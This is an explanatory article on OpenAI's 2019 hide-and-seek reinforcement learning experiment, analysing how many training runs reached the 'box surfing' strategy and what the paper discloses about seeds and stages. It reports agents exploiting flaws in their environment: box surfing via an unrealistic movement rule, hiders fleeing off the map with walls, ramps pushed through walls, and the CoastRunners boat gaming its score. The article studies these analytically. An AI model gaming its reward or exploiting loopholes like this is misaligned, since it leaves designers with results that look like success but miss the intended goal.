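# How many training runs reached box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

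## The hide-and-seek game, its agents and what a training seed is

In September 2019 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published an experiment in which software players, called agents, learned to play hide-and-seek in a small simulated physical world of walls, boxes and ramps. Nobody programmed their tactics. A learning algorithm adjusted their behavior over many millions of games according to how well each side did. During training the agents went through a series of strategies and counterstrategies, "as many as six" by OpenAI's count. The fifth, which became famous, was box surfing, in which a seeker climbs onto a box and rides it to the hiders' shelter to get in over the wall.

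*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the hide-and-seek story in a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers. *AgentGarten* (2026), a paper on agents that build up playbooks over rounds of play, uses the 2019 experiment as a point of comparison, citing shelters after roughly 25 million games and ramps after roughly 100 million. Both papers tell it as a single story, but OpenAI trained its agents more than once, each time from scratch, and a strategy that appears in one training run may not appear in the next. If seekers learned to surf boxes in every run, the rules and simulated physics seem to more or less dictate that strategy. If they learned it in only one of several runs, chance played a large part.

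Bowen Baker, Ingmar Kanitscheider, Todor Markov, Yi Wu, Glenn Powell, Bob McGrew and Igor Mordatch wrote *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on September 17, 2019, and revised it on February 11, 2020. It appeared as a poster at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. According to the paper's first footnote, Baker built the first version of the environment and got the first results in which skills appeared one after another, and Kanitscheider got the first results with tool use.

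### The rules

The game runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates solid bodies, their collisions and the forces on them. Each game, called an episode, lasts 240 time steps and sets one to three hiders against one to three seekers. The play area has three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and walls that no player can move. The program draws the layout at random for each game, so the players cannot rely on memorizing one floor plan. Researchers give the length of training in either episodes or frames. A frame is one time step of one game, so a million episodes make 240 million frames.

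Every player can move, turn, grab and drag an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so seekers cannot move a box that a hider has locked in a doorway.

For the first 40 percent of the episode, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. The hiders can use this time to run away or move objects. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight, and −1 if a seeker can see even one of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Teammates share the same score, so if two hiders sit behind a locked box while the third stands in plain view for the whole game, all three end with −144 and every seeker with +144. A hider therefore gains by sheltering its teammates as well as itself. As OpenAI put it, there are "no explicit incentives for agents to interact with objects"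 such as boxes and ramps, so the players learn to use them only because doing so changes who can see whom.

The researchers added a penalty of −10, equal to ten steps of losing, for any player that strays outside a square 18 meters on a side. According to Dharna and colleagues, the play area had no edge in an early version, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backward with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers responded by adding boundary walls and, apparently as a backup, the penalty. Because the published game includes these changes, training runs on earlier versions cannot be used to determine how often box surfing appears in it.

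### How the agents learn

Each player acts on a policy, a neural network that takes in the player's observations and gives a probability for each available action. The program draws an action from those probabilities, so a player may act differently in the same situation. The network's input is a list of positions and other properties, not an image. The list leaves out objects behind the player or outside its line of sight, but the network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. All players on both teams share one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), though each player observes and acts separately and has its own memory.

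Hiders and seekers run on the same weights, so the network practices against itself. This is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as agents' interaction with copies or past versions of themselves. In self-play, opponents are rarely far too strong or far too weak, a point that *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), from an earlier OpenAI project, made for simulated wrestlers and runners. The game therefore gets harder at about the rate the players improve.

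The learning rule is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. PPO alternates between playing and updating. It lets the current policy play a large number of games and records them, then goes through the record and shifts the policy toward actions that turned out better than expected and away from actions that turned out worse. The shift has a limit, because a policy that changes too much after one batch of games can easily get worse. In the form that Bansal and colleagues give, the algorithm maximizes the average, over the recorded steps, of

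min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here r is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability of it. A is the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it did than expected, and "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Bansal and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If an action had a probability of 10 percent and went better than expected, raising that probability to 12 percent increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Any larger increase has to wait for the next batch of games.

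A second network, called the value network, estimates from the state of the game how much reward is still to come, and the algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. In hide-and-seek, the value network receives the whole state during training, including objects and players that the agent cannot see. Suppose a seeker the hider can't see is about to come around the corner. The value network's estimate has already dropped, so the algorithm does not attribute the hider's bad luck to its last move. The value network plays no part in choosing actions, which a hider bases only on its own observations and memory.

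### Runs and seeds

A training run starts with a network whose weights are random numbers and ends when the researchers stop it. Another run starts over with fresh random weights. Strictly speaking, a seed is the number used to start a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a long stream of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same stream. Researchers usually give each run its own seed, so they also call the run itself a seed. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* uses the word this way in the caption of its main figure, which plots three independent runs.

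The run is the unit for counting how often a strategy appears. One run contains many millions of games, and seekers that have learned to surf may do it repeatedly, but all those games share one learning history, so together they count as one case.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare trained agents to laboratory rats. An algorithm with fixed settings is like a subspecies of rat, and a trained agent is like one animal. A researcher wouldn't judge the subspecies from one animal's trip through a maze. In their own demonstration, a single agent comes close to the best possible performance in a simple maze. To check whether this was luck, they train 30 agents with identical settings, and the best and worst differ widely.

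Training runs with identical settings can still differ. Patterson and colleagues describe the differences in terms of nature and nurture. Nature is the initial weights, which make two agents different before either has taken a step. Nurture is the stream of experience, which depends on the actions the program randomly draws and, in hide-and-seek, on the rooms it randomly generates and the number of players and boxes in them. Lesser sources of variation include the order in which the algorithm picks recorded steps for an update and small irregularities in the arithmetic of graphics chips.

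Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these sources of chance in agents that learn alone. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) controlled every source at once, and repeated runs came out identical. When only the initial weights varied, the results spread widely. When only early exploration varied, the spread was somewhat smaller, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) studied simulated bodies learning to move. It started two runs from each of ten combinations of initial weights and initial experience, and left all other randomness free. The shared start had only a limited effect on how similar the two runs turned out. Together, the results suggest that one sizable source of chance can be enough to make runs diverge, and that giving them the same start does not prevent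 this.

Some of these differences last. An agent with unlucky starting weights or unlucky random actions early in training can get stuck in a local optimum (a mediocre strategy that no small change improves) and never reach a high score. *Let's Play Again* (2019) gives this as a reason researchers train several seeds.

### Why small differences can grow

Two agents that begin differently in the same maze may well end up on the same route, because the maze doesn't change. In hide-and-seek, the problem keeps changing, because the seekers have to respond to whatever the hiders currently do, and the hiders have to respond to the seekers.

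The word "autocurricula" in the title of OpenAI's paper comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a 2019 DeepMind paper by Leibo, Hughes and colleagues. An autocurriculum is "a self-generated sequence of challenges". Learners that adapt to one another keep setting each other new tasks, so no designer has to invent them. Leibo and colleagues point out that when one learner changes strategy, the others adjust theirs, with cascading effects.

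A chance difference between two runs could grow during training because it changes what the seekers learn, even though the rules are the same. If the hiders in one run happen to become reliable at blocking doorways early on, the seekers face closed rooms in nearly every game, and a seeker that stumbles up a ramp and over a wall gets a reward it could hardly have got otherwise. If the hiders in another run block the doors only half the time, the seekers can do reasonably well by running through the gaps and have less to gain from the ramps.

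The closest evidence on how seeds affect behavior comes from Bansal and colleagues, who also used PPO, self-play and simulated physics. They report that different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviors. In one run, humanoid sumo wrestlers learned a stable stance and knocked opponents with their heads; in another, one wrestler learned to charge and the other to step aside at the edge of the ring. They also found that if each agent trained only against its opponent's latest version, one could pull ahead early and the other could not recover, so they had agents face randomly chosen older versions instead. Their competing agents learned separately, whereas both sides in hide-and-seek use the same network. Sharing a network may make a runaway lead less likely, but it does not guarantee equal skill at hiding and seeking.

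Self-play runs with different seeds do not always diverge, however. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested the common worry that independently trained agents settle on conventions that work only with their own copies. It trained five seeds of a driving system and tested all 25 pairings. Cars from different seeds performed nearly as well together as cars from the same seed. This counterexample has limited bearing on hide-and-seek, because drivers mostly share an interest in not colliding, which hiders and seekers do not. The test also measured success and realism at the end of training, while the question about box surfing concerns which strategies a run passes through on the way.

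An autocurriculum can also stop producing anything new. Leibo and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each change of strategy prompts the next and the players cycle through the same strategies. Box surfing comes late in the hide-and-seek sequence, after the hiders have learned to lock the ramps away, so the seekers have little reason to try it in a run that stalls or cycles before that point.

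## The six strategy stages and how box surfing works

At the start of a training run, the players move more or less at random. They first learn a crude strategy in which hiders run away and seekers chase them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* counts this as the first of six stages. In each later stage, one team learns to counter something the other team has just learned.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders start building shelters that the seekers can't see into. They drag boxes together or against existing walls and lock them in place. Every layout includes at least three elongated boxes, which make useful walls. The hiders build while the seekers are still frozen, and often each hider brings its own box.

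The shelters work for another 75 million episodes, until the seekers learn to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in over the wall. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders have learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase, far from where they will build, and lock them in place. They probably learn this quickly because they can already drag and lock boxes. The preparation phase is short, and one hider often has to prepare the fort while the other deals with the ramps, according to a TechCrunch report republished by the World Economic Forum (2019).

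After roughly 110 million episodes, the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool, and the researchers expected no new strategies. By 380 million total episodes, however, the seekers were getting into the shelters again by riding boxes. The hiders then learned surf defense, locking all the boxes they did not need before they started building.

The paper's text gives no figure for when surf defense emerged. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts it at 458 million games. The article puts box surfing at "almost 390 million", compared with 380 million in the paper, a difference small enough to be rounding. A larger uncertainty is what these numbers refer to, since the researchers plotted three runs but gave only one onset per stage.

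| Stage | Who adapts | What they learn | Onset (million episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both teams | to flee and to pursue | from the start |
| Fort building | hiders | to make a shelter of locked boxes | about 25 |
| Ramp use | seekers | to climb over the shelter wall | about 100 |
| Ramp defense | hiders | to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | about 110 |
| Box surfing | seekers | to ride a box to the shelter | 380 (almost 390 in Quanta Magazine) |
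| Surf defense | hiders | to lock the unused boxes first | 458 in Quanta Magazine |

### How a seeker surfs

Suppose the preparation phase has just ended and two hiders are in a closed shelter in the middle of the arena. They have locked both ramps at the edge but left one unused box unlocked.

A seeker drags the loose box across the arena to one of the locked ramps. The seeker cannot move the ramp but can still climb it. The seeker lets go of the box, goes round to the low end of the ramp, runs up and moves from the top onto the box. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so the detour to the edge is necessary.

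Once on top, the seeker grabs the box it is standing on and moves toward the shelter, and the box moves with it. When the box arrives, the seeker can drop down inside or just look over the wall, which is enough to score.

In real life this would not work. A person standing on a crate on a flat floor cannot drive it along by walking, because the feet push the crate backward exactly as hard as they push the person forward. The two forces cancel, and the pair as a whole goes nowhere except for what friction with the floor allows. The players in hide-and-seek have no feet. They are spheres, and their movement action applies a force directly to their own body, as if someone had strapped a small rocket to it. That force has no counterpart pushing back on the box. The grab action, meanwhile, ties a player to the nearest object for as long as the player keeps it switched on. Seeker and box therefore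 move as one body, and their shared acceleration is roughly

(F − friction) / (m + M)

where F is the force of the movement action, m the mass of the seeker and M the mass of the box. The same force lets a seeker drag a box while standing on the floor. It makes no difference to the movement action whether the seeker is touching the ground, so what drags a box from beside it also drives it from on top. As long as everybody stayed on the floor, that simplification had no visible effect.

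### Why the ramp defense had to come first

Before the hiders learn to lock the ramps, surfing is slower for a seeker than using a ramp directly. To get over a wall, a seeker can drag a ramp to it and climb. Surfing would mean fetching a box, taking it to the ramp, getting on top and riding back. The seeker would reach the same shelter later, and seekers have only 144 steps before the game ends.

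Once hiders use ramp defense, seekers can gain height only by climbing a locked ramp at the edge of the arena, far from the hiders they need to see. A box solves this problem because it can carry a seeker across the floor at that height.

Box surfing also depends on how the hiders defend against ramps, because seekers need a ramp to get onto a box. The hiders locked the ramps at the edge, where they were out of the way but still climbable. Quanta Magazine also describes hiders that hid the ramps inside their forts. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) reports that hiders in a smaller version of the game dragged the only ramp into their room and then blocked the doors with boxes. The skill progression in that version ends at ramp defense, although the game also differs from the original in other ways, with two boxes and one ramp. So a run can reach the fourth stage and still have hiders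 that leave the seekers no ramp to start surfing from.

### The 270 million episodes in between

About 270 million episodes passed between ramp defense and box surfing without a new stage, more than twice as many as the first four stages took. The players may well have kept improving at what they already did during that time. But a researcher who had stopped training at 200 or 300 million episodes would have reported four stages and had good reason to think the list was complete.

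One likely reason surfing took so long to emerge is that the seeker is usually rewarded only at the end. Dragging a box to the edge of the arena takes the seeker away from the hiders, and neither placing the box beside the ramp nor climbing up is rewarded unless the seeker happens to see a hider from the top. The seeker has to complete every step in order within one game before the learning algorithm has a success to reinforce.

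Suppose, using invented numbers, that the maneuver has five parts and that a seeker that has done the earlier parts does the next one by accident one time in 20. All five would then happen together once in 20⁵ games, or once in 3.2 million. That makes about 84 accidental successes in 270 million games. Each success raises the probability of the actions that led to it only a little, and the next few million games may not contain another.

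The same arithmetic shows why the strategy could spread fast once agents began to succeed at it. If training raised each of the five chances from 5 to 6 percent, the full sequence would become about two and a half times as common, because the five improvements multiply. The agents would then have more successes to learn from, so one would expect a skill like this to show long quiet periods followed by a fairly sudden change.

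The real seekers had some advantages over the invented ones. They already knew how to drag objects and climb ramps from the third stage, so much of the sequence reused old skills in a new order. But they had never had a reason to climb onto a box and then pull at it. The size of the arena probably matters too. Kanitscheider and Edwards enlarged theirs from 6 to 9 meters and note that this makes new skills harder to find, since players discover them by accidentally handling an object in a useful way, and such accidents are rarer in a larger space. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the hide-and-seek experiment on their own training system and found that doubling the size of the play area nearly doubled the time to ramp defense with the same computing resources. Part of that increase will be because the task itself is harder, as the hiders have farther to go in the same preparation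 time.

### Exploit or tactic?

Nobody at OpenAI had planned for box surfing. Bowen Baker told Inverse that the team was "probably the most surprised" to see it emerge, and told Quanta that it was exciting when it did. OpenAI's blog post describes some of the six strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported".

The researchers describe surfing in two ways. In the paper's main results, they present it as the fifth emergent strategy and part of the evidence that competition alone can lead agents to sophisticated tool use. In the closing discussion, they list it among examples of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies" in the design of the environment, along with hiders that ran off the map behind a movable shield. Later writers have mostly picked one of these descriptions. Quanta presents surfing as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined, while TechCrunch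 calls it the exploitation of "an unintended feature of the game world". Dharna and colleagues go further in *AI Finds A Way* and call it a bug in the physics simulator.

There are good reasons to treat box surfing as a tactic. No rule of the game forbids standing on boxes, and a surfing seeker is still finding hiders, which is what the reward is for. Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that exploit a badly chosen reward, like the boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race, from agents that pursue the right goal through a weakness in the simulated world. They place hide-and-seek in the second group, which seems correct for surfing. The hiders could also counter surfing with an ordinary move, locking the boxes, just as they had countered the ramps. The researchers left surfing in, although they had changed the game to stop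 hiders from running away.

However, the researchers built a simulated physical world because they hoped agents would learn skills that make sense in a physical world. Riding a box by pulling at it would fail with real boxes, so box surfing is weaker evidence that agents can learn such skills than fort building, which would work with real boxes.

The "simulator bug" label fits less well. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation, which traces surfing to the "agents' actuation mechanism", the rule that lets players push themselves whether or not they are on the ground. They inserted the words placing that mechanism in MuJoCo, the physics engine. MuJoCo correctly calculated what happens when a force acts on a body attached to a box, but OpenAI's researchers chose to give the players a force that needs no ground. OpenAI's blog post also describes an exploit that does come from the engine,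 in which hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle until it went through the wall and out of the game. Fixing that would require improving how the engine handles contact between solid objects, or at least building the walls differently. Letting players push only while they touch the floor would probably be enough to stop surfing, without changing MuJoCo or the reward.

Box surfing is therefore best described as a legal move that depends on an unrealistic design choice. Because that choice is part of the rules, seekers in every run of the published game have the same ability to push themselves while off the ground. Whether they find a use for it can differ from run to run.

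### What the reward curve leaves out

Anyone who wants to count runs needs a way to decide whether a given run has reached a stage. The obvious place to look is the score, and the score is a poor guide. Leave aside the penalty for straying outside, and a hider's total for one game is

144 × (2p − 1)

where p is the share of the 144 scoring steps in which all the hiders are out of sight. If they stay hidden half the time, the total is 0, and if they stay hidden three quarters of the time it is 72. Because the seekers receive the opposite, the score measures only how the two teams compare with each other. A pair of clumsy teams blundering about in the first hour of training can produce the same 0 as a pair of expert teams with forts and ramps. For this reason the blog post warns that reward cannot distinguish between teams that improve evenly and teams that have stopped improving.

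Hider reward does not always rise when the hiders learn a new defense. In the smaller game that Kanitscheider and Edwards used, it rises when the hiders learn to barricade themselves and again when they learn ramp defense, and it falls when the seekers learn to use the ramp. In the original experiment, however, hider reward kept falling after the hiders discovered surf defense. The researchers' explanation is that teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box. One unlocked box may be enough to let a surfer in. Ramp defense required the hiders to deal with two ramps, while surf defense may involve up to nine boxes in the same 96 steps. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

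### What the object statistics can detect

Because the score is not useful, the researchers tracked what the players did with the objects. They recorded the largest distance any box moved, the largest distance any ramp moved, the number of boxes locked at the end, and the number of ramps locked at the end. They also recorded these four measures for the preparation phase, which gives eight curves. Each curve shows the mean of three runs, and dotted lines show the individual runs.

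This works well for most stages. Hiders that build forts move and lock many more boxes in the preparation phase, and seekers that use ramps make the ramps travel farther during the main phase. Ramp defense is especially easy to detect, because only hiders can lock ramps during the preparation phase. Mei and colleagues use the number of ramps locked in that phase as their learning curve when they test the larger arena. They describe the 2019 experiment as having four stages, ending with ramp defense, although one of them, Yi Wu, also worked on the original paper. Their replication stops at ramp defense, so their report of reproducing OpenAI's result several times faster is not evidence for or against box surfing.

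Box surfing is hard to detect in the movement statistics. The only trace the researchers mention is a "slight increase" in box movement during the main phase. The way they measured movement helps explain why the increase is slight. Riding a box for six meters counts the same as dragging it six meters along the floor. The statistic also records only the largest movement of any box, so the ride doesn't register if another box has already traveled seven meters in the same game. In its post, OpenAI makes a similar complaint that the total distance an object moves does not show its direction.

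Surf defense is easier to see because the hiders lock more boxes in the preparation phase. However, an increase in locked boxes doesn't reliably show that the seekers were surfing. Hiders might also lock more boxes because they are building larger forts, or because they have become quicker and have steps to spare. Finding out the reason requires watching the seekers.

### A test for a single run

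A better test would detect box surfing directly. The paper doesn't include one, but it would be simple to write because the simulator tracks every object's position at every step. Here is one possible version.

To test whether a run reached box surfing, a researcher can save the network every 10 million episodes during training, then have each saved network play 1,000 games against itself, on the same 1,000 layouts every time. A game counts as a surfing game if, during the main phase, a seeker rests on top of a box and grips it while the box moves, for at least ten steps in a row and at least two meters. These two conditions exclude a seeker that lands on a box by accident and nudges it. The run has reached box surfing when at least 5 percent of the games are surfing games in each of two successive saved networks, and the first of the two marks the onset.

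A sample of 1,000 games is precise enough for this purpose. If the true share is 5 percent, the standard error is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points, so the measured share will nearly always fall between 3.5 and 6.5 percent. The 5 percent threshold is arbitrary, so a careful researcher would also report the onset at 1 and 20 percent. If the three dates were close together, the choice of threshold would hardly matter.

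Some minimum share is necessary because players that draw their actions at random will eventually do almost anything once. In a run of several hundred million games, the first time a seeker rode a box may have been an accident that taught the network nothing. *AgentGarten* could date its milestones by round, with a shelter by round 4 and a ramp crossing by round 10, because its players were pretrained models, the recorded run had only five games per round, and people could look at what happened.

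In surf defense, the hiders lock all the spare boxes, so the seekers have nothing to ride. The share of games with surfing could then fall back below 5 percent even though the seekers still know how to surf, so a run that has passed the threshold once should still count as having reached box surfing. If the hiders in some run learned to lock the boxes very early, surfing might never become common enough to pass the threshold. To cover this case, the tester could also have the seekers play against hiders saved earlier in the same run, when they locked the ramps but not the boxes.

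### How an average can hide a run

The test has to apply to each run separately, because an average over runs can be the same whether all of them surf or only one does. Here are two invented experiments with three runs each. The numbers are the rise in box movement, in meters, after surfing first appears.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
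| Experiment 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first hypothetical experiment, seekers in all three runs surf occasionally. In the second, seekers in run A surf constantly and those in the other two runs never do. The mean curve rises by half a meter in both, so "slight increase" would fairly describe either. The dotted lines for individual runs help only if the change in each run is large compared with its normal variation, and half a meter may not be.

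An average also blurs the timing. Suppose all three runs reach surfing, at 300, 380 and 460 million episodes, and in each the share of surfing games jumps from 0 to 60 percent within a few million episodes. The mean climbs to 20 percent at 300 million, 40 percent at 380 million and 60 percent at 460 million. The mean alone would suggest that players learned to surf gradually over 160 million episodes, although in each run they learned within a few million. A reader could reasonably place the onset at 300 million, where the mean first rises, or at 380 million, where it passes half its final height.

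Averaged curves can hide how many runs reached a stage, as happened with an earlier part of the same game. Kanitscheider and Edwards trained at least eight runs under each of several conditions and used ramp movement to detect ramp use and ramp defense. In most conditions a second network, the teacher, chose where the boxes and ramps started, aiming for layouts the players could still learn from. With the best kinds of teacher, every run reached ramp use and about nine in ten or more went on to ramp defense. With random layouts, 60 percent of the runs reached ramp use and 25 percent reached ramp defense. The averaged curves show only less ramp movement in the random condition, which could equally mean that the players in all its runs had learned to use the ramp a little. Kanitscheider and Edwards explain that the average is low because only some of the runs learned to use it, and they give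 the percentages for each stage alongside the curves.

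## What OpenAI disclosed about how many runs reached each stage

OpenAI's paper and blog post do not give the number of training runs that reached box surfing. The main result in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* is based on three runs, which the researchers plotted as dotted lines around the mean. They did not list the last stage each run reached or the episode at which it entered each stage. The text alone leaves open whether seekers learned to surf in one, two, or all three runs.

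OpenAI also trained agents in altered versions of the game, and some of these agents got through all six stages. Including the main result, seekers learned to surf in at least four runs. But OpenAI did not publish the total number of runs it trained, so readers can't calculate the share that reached surfing.

### "As many as six"

The closest thing to a count in OpenAI's post is the phrase "as many as six", which gives the maximum number of stages. It implies that at least one run reached the sixth stage, but not how many did. The phrase would be accurate if one run reached the sixth stage and two stopped at the fourth. It would also be accurate if all three reached the sixth, because agents in some of the altered games stopped after two or four stages, and the researchers may have written "as many as" with those in mind.

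Elsewhere OpenAI worded it differently. The opening paragraph of the same post says that agents build "a series of six distinct strategies and counterstrategies", which sounds like something that happens in every run. The paper's abstract reports "clear evidence of six emergent phases", which a single well-documented run would be enough to support. In Quanta Magazine, the experiment "went through six phases", as though there had been only one run and it had reached the last phase. All of these statements can be accurate, but they describe which strategies the game can produce, not how often it produces them.

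### The three plotted runs

The researchers plotted the three runs in two figures. One shows the reward over the first 500 million episodes of training, and the other shows the eight object statistics.

Readers can try to infer from the figures how far each run got. The most useful curve is the number of boxes locked during the preparation phase. The reward figure is less useful because the score only compares the two teams. If the hiders in a run learned surf defense, that run's dotted line for locked boxes should climb after its seekers began to surf, which at the reported pace would be after 380 million episodes. Before that climb, the distance boxes travel in the main phase should rise slightly as the seekers start riding them. Seeing both changes in that order would be decent evidence that the run's seekers surfed, while a rise in locked boxes alone would be weaker evidence.

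Where the dotted lines overlap, a reader can calculate the third run's value by multiplying the mean by three and subtracting the other two runs. If the mean is 4 locked boxes and the two visible lines are at 3 and 4, the hidden line must be at 5. Checking the order of events is harder because it requires matching each run's line across panels, and there may be no sure way to do that unless the lines have labels or colors.

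The plot ends only 42 million episodes after surf defense appeared, if Quanta Magazine's figure of 458 million episodes is right. A run that developed 10 percent more slowly would reach surf defense at about 504 million episodes, just past the end of the plot. The plot would show no jump in locked boxes for that run, even though its seekers would have been surfing for some 80 million episodes. So a flat line for locked boxes would not prove that a run never reached surfing. A run would have to be almost a third slower than the reported pace for surfing itself to fall off the plot.

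The reported onsets also don't establish how many runs reached box surfing. If 380 million is an average of three separate onsets, all three runs reached it, because a run that never got there has no onset to average. If the researchers took the number from one typical run, or from the point where the mean curve begins to move, it doesn't show whether all three did. The 458 million for surf defense is precise enough that someone may have read it off a particular curve or log, but that is a guess, and the curve could have been the mean.

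### Seven versions of the game

The most informative evidence is a small table in the paper's appendix. Much of the default game is random, and the researchers tested how much the sequence of strategies depends on that randomness. They recorded how many stages appeared in the default game and in each of six altered versions.

| Set-up | Number of set-ups | Stages reached | Last strategy to appear | Box surfing? |
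|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default game, one to three players per team | 1 | 6 | surf defense | yes |
| Altered games with one player per team | 2 | 6 | surf defense | yes |
| Altered game that stopped later | 1 | 4 | ramp defense | no |
| Altered games that stopped early | 3 | 2 | fort building | no |

Agents got through fewer stages when the researchers removed the walls or too much of the randomness. The researchers did not report how many runs each row of their table was based on.

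One plausible reason randomness helps is that it produces lucky accidents. When the program places objects differently in every game, a ramp will sometimes start next to where the hiders build, and a seeker that climbs it by chance can see over the wall. If the ramp always starts far away, that accident may never happen.

Box surfing appeared in three of the seven set-ups. Four set-ups got as far as ramp defense, and all but one of them went on to surfing. In the other three, the agents never got past fort building, so the situation that makes surfing worthwhile never arose. Those three show that the early stages can fail to appear, but they are little evidence of what seekers do once the hiders have locked the ramps.

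That one exception is hard to interpret because the researchers may have stopped training the four-stage set-up too early to see box surfing. In the main experiment, box surfing appeared long after ramp defense.

The table is harder to use because it doesn't give the number of runs per row. A "6" could mean that every run in that set-up reached the last stage or that the best of several did, and a "2" could come from a single unlucky run. In the smaller game that Kanitscheider and Edwards used, only a quarter of the runs with random layouts reached ramp defense. A researcher who trained a single such run would have had a three in four chance of missing ramp defense, and could have concluded that the set-up does not support it.

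### Why at least four runs reached box surfing

The number of game versions that reached the sixth stage still gives a minimum for the number of runs that reached box surfing. Each run uses one version throughout, so different versions that reached the sixth stage must have involved different runs. Each of those runs must also have passed through the fifth stage, box surfing, because hiders learn to lock up their spare boxes in response to seekers who ride them.

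At least one run of the default game therefore reached box surfing, as did at least one run of each of the two altered games with one player per team. The fourth run comes from a test in which the researchers gave each agent its own network instead of a shared one. Those agents also reached all six stages, but they needed more games.

The minimum of four runs would fall to three if OpenAI trained the separate networks in one of the one-on-one games and counted that run in the table. This seems unlikely, because the researchers present separate networks as a departure from their usual method and the table as a test of the environment. The true number could be well above four. The minimum would rise to six if all three plotted runs of the default game reached box surfing. The researchers may also have trained several runs in each of the other set-ups.

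Four runs are good evidence that box surfing was not a fluke. If each run had a one in five chance of finding it, and OpenAI trained one run in each of these four set-ups, the chance that all four would find it would be (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625.

OpenAI may have trained many more runs than it described. Suppose it trained ten runs in each set-up and recorded the best one, and each run had a one in five chance of reaching surfing. Each set-up would then have about an 89 percent chance of producing at least one surfing run, and there would be about a 63 percent chance that all four did. The evidence in the paper would look the same whether most runs reached surfing or, as in this example, most failed. Ten runs per set-up may be unrealistic given the resources each run needed, but OpenAI did not publish the number, so the lower bound cannot be turned into a success rate.

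The researchers reported versions of the game that fell short, which suggests they were not picking out only their successes. Within each version, they could still have reported the best run without meaning to mislead anyone, since the table was meant to show how the environment affects the agents.

The four cases also show that surfing does not depend on hiders and seekers sharing a network, or on teamwork, since a lone seeker learned it against a lone hider. All four have the same unusual movement rule, so we can't tell from them whether surfing would appear without it.

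### Other variants and exploits

OpenAI also built other versions of hide-and-seek, including a simpler "quadrant" game set around a room in one part of the arena and a version with food. The researchers discuss results from both but do not give the number of runs. Their tests of different batch sizes (how much experience the agents collect before each update) measure how quickly agents reach ramp defense, so they can't be used to count the runs that went on to surf.

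The "Surprising behaviors" section of OpenAI's post describes how agents exploited the environment or the physics engine. Here too, the post does not say how many runs showed each exploit, or when in the game's development it appeared.

That information would matter most for the trick of pushing ramps out of the game through a wall. Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, writes only that the bots worked it out "at one point". If hiders in a run of the published game learned to throw out both ramps reliably before the seekers learned to surf, the seekers would have no way onto a box and would probably never learn to surf. If the exploit appeared only in an early version, or worked only now and then, it would have little effect on the number of runs that reached surfing.

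OpenAI introduces its list of exploits by mentioning "many lessons learned along the way to this result", which suggests that at least some of the exploits came from earlier versions. But the researchers also class box surfing as an exploit, and it appeared in the final experiment. So the list does not show whether ramp removal happened in any of the three plotted runs.

### What the researchers told reporters

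Quanta Magazine interviewed Bowen Baker, the paper's lead author, and his co-author Igor Mordatch, and Inverse also interviewed Baker. Neither article gives the number of runs in which box surfing happened.

Benson writes in Inverse that the whole development took place over "nearly 500 million games", but this figure seems to describe a single run. It matches the length of the axis on which the researchers plotted each run, and three runs of that length would total almost 1.5 billion games. The article's subheading, "It only took 4,000 games over five days", is even less reliable, because 4,000 is the number of games that Baker said were running in parallel.

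The number of runs may have got lost because it is natural to describe training as a sequence of events: the hiders built forts, the seekers brought ramps, and the hiders locked the ramps. A reporter who hears it that way has no particular reason to ask whether the same thing happened in other runs.

Press coverage went beyond these two articles. In *Hide_and_seek*, a short note on his website, Baker (2019) mentions the Financial Times, Vox, MIT Tech Review, TechCrunch, IEEE, New Scientist, VentureBeat and Sync. One of these outlets could have published a remark about individual runs.

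More recently, Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, 16 directly from the scientists involved and the rest from public sources, sometimes asking the researchers for further details. They also set out to verify the stories' historical accuracy. Their passage on box surfing explains how the trick works but doesn't say how many runs reached it. The omission is minor, since they collected the stories to show what unexpected things AI systems can do, and a single run is enough to show that.

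### The review record and the two versions of the paper

ICLR's program lists the paper as a poster and also in a session called "Orals/Spotlights: Multiagent Systems", which means the organizers selected it for a talk. ICLR conducts much of its reviewing in public and posts reviews and authors' replies online. Reviewers of reinforcement learning papers often ask about seeds, so these exchanges are among the likelier places to find an explicit count of how many runs reached each stage.

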